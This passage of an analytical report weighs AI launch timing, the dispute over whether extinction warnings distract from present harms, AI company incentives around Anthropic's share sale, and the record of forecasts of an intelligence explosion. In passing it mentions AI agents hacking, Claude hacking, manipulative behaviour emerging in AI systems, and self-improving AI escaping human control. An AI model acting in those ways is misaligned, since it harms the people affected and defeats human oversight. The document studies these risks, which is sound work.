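Bostrom notes in a footnote that his probability of catastrophe can also represent the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A LessWrong reader illustrated the implication with a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. People would live another 42 years on average, slightly more than the present 40, so this launch passes the simplest test. Almost everyone would find it monstrous. Yet the original gamble seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, because the surviving 3% could have descendants, while a failed gamble would leave nobody alive.

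Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. His later models include more of the relevant considerations. He also suggested that there may be a moral difference between actively killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to advance. The deal would also leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives, which some people would count against it.

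His first point is right about the 97%, but the problem remains in the later models. The same reader calculated that, with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, people in the basic timing model would launch at a risk of 32%. The distinction between killing and allowing is also of limited help, since somebody would have to decide to launch a system knowing it had about a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

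### People who do not yet exist

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that, from the impersonal view, safety should take clear priority over speed. Delay postpones an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would prevent all of them. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of a billion-year future, no more than the expected loss from a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. As Bostrom now summarises the paper, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential.

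Häggström finds the new focus on existing people very uncharacteristic of him. But the two papers are consistent, because their calculations include different people. On the impersonal view, the main danger of waiting is that something other than AI could destroy humanity in the meantime, and ordinary deaths matter much less. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the risk from AI starts at 20%, and safety work reduces that risk by 10% a year. A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI was below 1%, while someone who cared only about the lifespans of people now alive would wait eight months.

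Most people care about both the people alive now and those who might live later. Bostrom argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to caring equally about everyone who might ever live, and notes that they spend little on the distant future. A reader answered that nearly any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to have a happy life. On a strict person-affecting view, however, the end of humanity would not in itself be a loss.

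Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. But this argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

Even modest concern for later generations delays the best launch date considerably. One reader reprogrammed the basic timing model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and the chance of extinction at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. People could still expect about 1,000 more years each. Because life expectancy hardly changes near the date that maximizes it, giving up just 1% would allow a wait of a little over three years and reduce the chance of extinction to 14%.

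## The case that talk of urgency distorts priorities

Bostrom weighs the people who die of ageing against the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Some critics think such talk is harmful whether or not an intelligence explosion ever comes. They believe alarm about the future draws attention away from damage AI is already doing, and that companies use it to raise money and excuse a race. They also fear that a sense of emergency weakens ordinary checks on power, and that people will stop listening after enough predicted dates pass without an intelligence explosion.

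These claims are about how people react to warnings, so measurements of AI progress cannot settle them. People can believe them without thinking superintelligence is far off. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote *AI 2027*, makes one of these complaints about the AI companies.

### Alarm and present harms

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They argued that AI was already causing harm, was sure to worsen inequality, and could help governments and companies restrict people's freedom. They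 added that people could start work on those problems at once, and doubted that a society unwilling to do so would cope with anything harder. They also expected that a person misusing AI could do whatever a rogue system might do, and much sooner.

Their conclusion depends on a premise about timing that was reasonable in 2023. Many forecast timelines have since become much shorter, and anyone who believes them can apply the same test of urgency and reach the opposite conclusion. The point about misuse does not depend on timing in the same way.

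*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, argues that society has a limited capacity to deal with dangers. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can think about only so many dangers. Public attention also tends to gather in one place, because people take cues from one another about what to worry about. The essay draws a comparison with asteroids. An impact could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing one because more likely problems need the money.

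Richards and colleagues also claimed that giving priority to extinction may hinder work on known harms, but not the other way round. Rules written for hypothetical future systems may fit present ones badly. Limits on releasing AI models openly, for example, could help prevent a runaway system but get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Yet their essay also gives examples of work on extinction that would help now, such as detecting unintended manipulative behaviour that emerges in AI systems. If capacity is limited, laws about present harms use it up too. This asymmetry would hold if the danger of extinction were remote, as Richards and colleagues believed. They expected several obvious checkpoints on the way, since a machine would need fully automated mines, factories and power plants before it could do without people.

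In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that people were "once again" discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers. Her example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries can work to reduce future suffering while remaining unaware of people suffering now, and points to the damage misinformation has already done in places such as Kenya.

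At least one campaigning group, the Future of Life Institute, does not fit this picture. The nonprofit has warned about superintelligence for years, and it also grades AI companies on safety. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), expert reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military work as an emerging present harm, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans. Present harms and extinction risks also now partly overlap. Shoker worries that extinction talk displaces subjects such as hacking by AI agents, but those incidents are also the main reason many people take loss of control seriously.

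### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the most direct test of whether alarm distracts people. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All came from a paid survey platform, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

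The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on a single topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI could cause. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

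If alarm distracts people, those who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings, and whether each change remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
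| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
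| Impact of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

People who read the headlines about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it. The only result that suggests distraction came from the second study, where readers of those headlines thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. This effect disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Across all the groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

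Participants also expected the two kinds of harm to have about equal impact if they occurred. Since extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software, many of them may have used the scale to express general concern rather than to compare the size of the harms. If so, the ratings would be a poor guide to how the same people would divide a budget.

This limits what the experiments can show about priorities. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a legislator who spends a month on one bill cannot spend it on another. The participants also read five headlines once, which is very different from hearing warnings for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly argues that the result counts against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

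In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. When she announced the paper on social media, she made the stronger claim, also in its title, that existential risks do not distract from immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that quotes her announcement, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support the more cautious wording in the news release.

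### Attention, laws and money

Evidence about institutions is harder to interpret. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) divides the complaint into two steps. First, talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. Second, these effects would have to detract from work on present harms.

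Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of these steps. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the money and the worry more simply. California's governor had vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models while signing several about deepfakes and other fake content. They accepted that some trade-offs probably exist, since removing biased text from training data, for instance, might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which gives him a stake in the answer, though readers can check the examples.

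Part of their case comes from Grunewald's analysis in late 2023, after prominent warnings of extinction that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Public interest in organisations that work on AI ethics mostly held steady or grew, judging by Google searches. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The exception was the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four sessions about risks dealt with subjects related to extinction.

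This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in almost every AI topic, so groups working on present harms might have grown even faster without talk of extinction. Their budgets could also have grown while their share of total funding shrank. The grants and searches date from 2023 and the experiments from 2024, long before the much larger wave of alarm in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His posts about the danger reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

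People did not forget their other complaints about AI, at least during that wave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the surge in safety concerns coincided with a growing backlash over data centres, electricity bills and jobs, which had made AI a central issue in the midterm elections. This fits the idea that worries about AI reinforce one another, but safety concerns could also have displaced some attention from subjects that fewer voters care about, such as military targeting or biased software, which are the kind Shoker's complaint concerns.

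The argument over attention rests on a disagreement about the size of the danger. If extinction is a fantasy, any effort to prevent it is wasted, even if no other cause loses funding. But if the chance is one in ten this decade, few people would object to diverting some attention from other causes. Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* reported comments on the 2023 statement by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. He listed misuse and misinformation as problems to deal with alongside future threats, rather than asking people to choose between them.

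### Who gains from saying it is close

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of AI hype, thinks AI companies gain the most from talk of urgency. He wrote *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* in November 2025, after one of the scenario's creators had moved his forecast later. In it, he repeated his earlier charge that scenarios like *AI 2027* are "practically marketing materials" for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that investors who believe human-level AI is imminent will hand over enormous sums, and that a vivid story by outsiders draws attention away from weaknesses in the companies' own claims. He added that the United States had built its AI policy, and much of its economy, around a date that was never well founded.

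His evidence for the effect on policy is thin. Vice President Vance had mentioned *AI 2027*, and Marcus believed that the White House took its cues from podcasts that had promoted it but refused to let him reply. That shows officials had heard of the scenario, but not which decisions would have been different without it. If it influenced them, they seem to have accepted the part about AI arriving soon and ignored the part about it killing everyone. President Trump has since called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China.

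The commercial motive is easier to document. Anthropic and OpenAI issued some of their strongest warnings in September 2026, as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were building a "moat" with safety as the reason. Presenting themselves as the safest bet could attract investors, chipmakers and partners that might otherwise back smaller competitors.

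A motive for saying something does not make it false. An outside group, METR, also concluded that Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Coxon gave up his job to issue his warning, and told people it was not a "marketing stunt". Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #195* that Coxon has also pledged to donate his equity. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that a company which exaggerated them would invite regulation. This argument is weaker when regulation looks unlikely, as it did under Trump. A company can then tell the public, at little risk to itself, that its technology is frighteningly powerful, and present the same claim to investors as good news.

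Kokotajlo also objects to the companies' warnings, but for a different reason than Marcus, who fears they will persuade people of something untrue. Kokotajlo thinks the danger is real and suspects that the warnings are a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act. He fears that people will hear them, feel that somebody is dealing with the danger, and do nothing.

### The November statement on Anthropic

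On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of exploiting the fear of AI. They say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet races to build it first, and uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. In 2023 critics had accused the Center for AI Safety itself of helping the industry by publishing its extinction statement, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed.

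Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* sets out the specific charges:

- In its share filing, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage.
- In February 2026 it dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures.
- According to the Center for AI Safety, it tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

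Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told The National (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026) that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast about self-improvement "in private" to investors. But the IPO filing is public, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing risks legal penalties, so Anthropic's claims about self-improvement are harder to dismiss as advertising. The filing also strengthens the charge that Anthropic is racing, because the company has told prospective investors that the process it calls dangerous is good for business.

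*AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Marcus signed, as did Nate Soares, who wants governments to stop AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. The statement contains no forecast, and people who disagree this much cannot share one. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that the signatories all recognised the danger of a company convincing itself that its own dominance is "the greater good". The signatures show how widely people distrust Anthropic's position, but they are not evidence that warnings about an explosion have made anyone build AI faster.

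Tegmark's own organization, the Future of Life Institute, is among those who fear the intelligence explosion itself. In its *Statement* (June 2026), it warned of a "runaway to superintelligence". The institute welcomes talk of urgency but objects to what Anthropic does after joining in that talk.

### How fear could feed a race

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to compete over AI. According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editors thought this competition benefits technology companies, weakens calls for regulation and makes a catastrophic conflict with AI weapons more likely. The philosopher David Thorstad has made a similar point about tensions between states. Neither argument includes a measurement of the effect, and countries would have commercial and military reasons to compete over AI even without talk of extinction.

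The reasoning inside one company is better documented. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes Coxon as saying that his former colleagues understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". A former employee quoted in The Week's *Anthropic* described a related belief, that because the staff are trying to benefit humanity, it is "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. Both accounts come from people who left, but Amodei has publicly made a version of the argument, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

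In this reasoning, the danger is a reason to go faster. The belief that an explosion is near can equally support a treaty or a pause. It becomes a case for racing when people add that rivals are worse and that nobody can stop them. The Week also quotes the journalist Charlie Warzel, who thinks talk of inevitability does the most damage, because the industry uses it to hold everyone else "hostage". He objects to the claim that nobody can prevent superintelligence, which is separate from the claim that it is close. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, treat the danger as urgent but reject the race.

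### What the companies answer

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's fullest answer, which he gave in October 2026 to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had published a list of Anthropic's failings. Amodei called his strategy a "race to the top", arguing that a company that builds AI responsibly can raise standards across the industry, and that it has much more influence if its models are among the best. He said Anthropic had taken steps that helped safety and cost it money, which included supporting a California safety law when AI regulation was unpopular, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying the release of Claude Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

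Calvin's list included the abandoned commitment to pause and deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei replied that the change to the pause policy gave Anthropic necessary flexibility and that the deals were ordinary business. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration. Mowshowitz thinks the sacrifices were real but that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

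Both companies have also slowed down at times. OpenAI paused training first. Anthropic then said on 30 November, less than two weeks after its share sale, that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Sacrifices like these are better evidence than promises, and they count against the theory that the warnings are only marketing. They do not answer the charge of racing, because someone could sincerely believe in a race to the top, make real sacrifices for it, and still push competitors to move faster. Testing the race-to-the-top theory would require knowing whether other companies copied Anthropic's safeguards more than they hurried to match its models. Amodei gives examples of what Anthropic has done, but these are weak evidence of how its rivals would have behaved without it.

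### Emergency powers and ordinary accountability

People accept things in an emergency that they would otherwise resist, such as secret decisions and broad powers for whoever is in charge. Lazar and colleagues worried about this in 2023, saying that the industry leaders who had signed the extinction statement were asking for regulation that would entrench their own companies. They compared these leaders to people who sell fire and also want to be trusted as the firefighters. They also asked the more basic question of whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted superhuman AI at all. Richards and colleagues feared that even a moderate version of the extinction argument would end in government control like that over nuclear weapons research.

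Some developments in 2026 seem to fit this concern. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's centre for testing AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to write their own auditing rules and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the centre. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought some of its provisions were stronger than those of a rival bill, but Calvin objected that it required the federal government to meet a very high standard before blocking a dangerous system.

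Mistral, a French company that releases models for anyone to download and modify, told Axios that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral has an interest in saying so, because strict rules on open models would hurt its business and the Future of Life Institute had just given it the lowest safety score of any company. Its objection is still sound. Anthropic, for example, decided how much of METR's report the public could read.

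But secrecy is often hard to blame on alarm about an intelligence explosion. Anthropic defended its redactions partly on ordinary commercial grounds. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House has a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models and decided not to release it to the public. The president calls the danger a hoax, so he is unlikely to have kept the framework secret out of fear of extinction. Governments and companies like to keep secrets anyway, though an emergency gives them another reason to do so.

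The risk of an intelligence explosion is sometimes a good reason for secrecy. If a discovery would let any laboratory speed up its research threefold, publishing it would bring an explosion closer. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a secret protects the public or a company's lead, so somebody independent has to see the material and be free to say whether the secrecy is justified. Stosz doubted that evaluators inside the companies would have enough access and independence to do this.

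Many of the people who sound most alarmed want more accountability. Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to see inside AI companies. Advocacy groups have started to sue these companies over the risk of losing control of their systems, which puts the dispute before ordinary courts. Amodei also rejects giving up human control for safety. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Earlier in 2026, he had told the *New York Times* that in some safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

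The complaint is therefore strongest against particular proposals, such as letting companies choose their own examiners, and weak as an objection to urgency in general. It also matters whether emergency measures expire, because a government that takes a power on the grounds that an intelligence explosion might come within two years could easily keep it for longer.

### What a missed date costs

Missed dates can also damage trust. Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt misled when *AI 2027*'s creator moved his forecast. If officials react this way, they will be less likely to believe the next warning, even if the evidence for it is better. One adviser's reaction is limited evidence, but the worry is reasonable because people have heard for decades that thinking machines are coming soon.

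The usual reply is that a forecast with a wide range is not refuted when its most likely year passes without the event. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still sees an 80% chance that the event won't happen then.

The passing year does count for something, and it is possible to work out how much. Suppose an official gives equal credit to two forecasters, one who put the chance for 2027 at 20% and one who put it at 2%. If nothing happens that year, the official should now trust the first forecaster with a probability of

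0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) ≈ 45%

which is only slightly less than before. Had the first forecaster been 90% sure, the same calculation would give about 9%. The damage depends almost entirely on how confident the forecast was.

This reply defends a single forecast much better than a series of them. Someone who always expects the explosion soon, and explains each time that the range was wide, should gradually lose credibility. If the first forecaster gives each new year a 20% chance and the second gives each a 2% chance, five years without an explosion should lower the official's trust in the first from 50% to about 27%.

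The reply also assumes that the audience heard the range. *AI 2027* puts one year in its title, and few people who repeat the title will add the probabilities. Readers who took the year as a fixed date were mistaken, but the title made that mistake easy. In November 2026, Mowshowitz avoided this problem by writing that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, and then adding, "We also might not." Nobody could feel cheated by that forecast, but nobody could check it afterwards either, because it gave no probability.

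Marcus was less careful in arguing for a later date. He declared that artificial general intelligence would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and gave no range. A year later, the AI Futures Project was again forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That milestone is not quite the same as Marcus's, and neither deadline has passed.

Other sceptics have already misjudged the pace of AI progress. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* told policymakers that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. It concluded that there was still plenty of time to work out how to control superintelligence, and that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. Thirteen months later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was completing about a quarter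 of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision.

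## How well the timing of an intelligence explosion can be forecast

Recent sceptics have tended to underestimate AI progress, but many older forecasts overestimated it. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge quoted this forecast in 1993 and gave his own range of 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years.

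Vinge relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. To get a date from that trend, he also had to know how much computing power would be enough. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than usually assumed, in which case computers could have been ten billion times too weak. An explosion before 2030 would prove Vinge's dates right, but it would be weak evidence for his method, because many people were making guesses and one of them was likely to be right.

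### A collection of old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to judge the record of AI forecasts as a whole. Their collection of 257 predictions went back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong turned each of those into a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions the paper attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is poor support for the theory.

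The paper's most striking conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, and they accept the correction. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were among five people who had ended up in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on:

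| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Each group is small, but the groups do seem to differ. People who work on general AI may expect it sooner because they know more about it, or because people who already think it is near are more likely to choose that work.

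AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions, still shows that people before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. This is discouraging because the expected wait should have become shorter if forecasters had been converging on a real date. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the wait had little time to shrink.

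The spreadsheet error also doesn't affect the paper's explanation of why experts should be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. People develop good judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Nobody forecasting human-level AI had either advantage. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can often estimate how long a large but ordinary engineering project will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. Extrapolating a trend can therefore give a date for an intelligence explosion only if no new idea is needed, and AI researchers still disagree about whether one is.

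### Surveys of AI researchers

People who publicly predict a date may have unusually exciting views. AI Impacts compared them with similar people who had answered surveys and found that the survey dates were about ten years later. Surveys are therefore a better guide to what researchers in general believe.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, ran the largest survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023, with 2,778 participants who had recently published in leading venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The 2022 survey had put that date at 2060, only one year different from the 2016 survey. The thirteen-year shift came in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

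Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average. Researchers expected most of these tasks within ten years anyway, so the dates had less room to move, but the thirteen-year jump still looks disproportionate. The jump may reflect a change of mood as well as new evidence.

The wording of the question mattered even more than the events of that year. Researchers who said how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50% gave answers that implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 for those who gave the chance that it would happen within certain numbers of years. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The gap between tasks and occupations that Yudkowsky pointed out in the 2016 survey also remained. The forecast date for every occupation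 was 2116, almost seventy years later than for every task.

The surveys are better evidence of the direction of change than of the date. Even the wording that produced the longer wait gave 34 years, less than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. The 2023 respondents were also far too cautious about some tasks. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list, but OpenAI's agents solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, about three years later.

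### Panels of forecasters

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent answers from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a very good professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

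The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The experts' uncertainty was very wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median date moves to roughly the late 2050s.

The same panel underestimated how quickly AI would progress in the near term. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon any AI would reach by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate, would be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts had expected 8 hours by 2030, but an estimate from benchmark scores later put GPT-6 Astra at around 11. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and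 Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. These errors are a reason to treat the panel's later dates with caution, but they do not prove that 2050 is too late, since AI could do well on tests long before it could do most jobs.

The panel's questions have also drawn criticism. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the institute in which people answering in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in the form "one in so many", with examples for comparison, the estimate changed by a factor of 750,000. Few people have practice with such questions, so the wording probably had a large effect on their answers.

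Forecasters do much better when they are predicting results on a known test a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of these people were fairly junior AI professionals who expected very capable AI soon.

| What they predicted | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
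| Machine-learning research problems (1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

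The forecasts for research and mathematics were almost exactly right, but even these unusually bullish forecasters expected only half the actual revenue. They also expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

The benchmark results did not show whose longer-term forecasts were better. People who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as well as those who expected it later. One possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but AGI to arrive late if they think the tests leave out much of what a job requires. Years of accurate benchmark forecasts might not settle that disagreement.

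### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews can show why people disagree, which surveys often cannot. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies or nonprofits.

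Twenty of the 25 researchers named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 mentioned technical limits that made them doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from today's coding tools to automated research that needed no breakthrough. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance, but one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

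Neither company researchers nor academics are neutral judges. Company researchers see systems that outsiders don't, and several had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one said that anybody who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

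The study is too small and selective to show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed were probably more interested in the topic than those who did not. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic.

### How the forecasts behind AI 2027 changed

The most closely documented forecast of an intelligence explosion shows how quickly such dates can move. In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues centred their scenario on 2027, the year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's at 2031.

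The median forecasts were later than 2027 because AI can arrive much later than expected, but not much earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. It said the scenario stayed centred on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

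The table gives the authors' median dates for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
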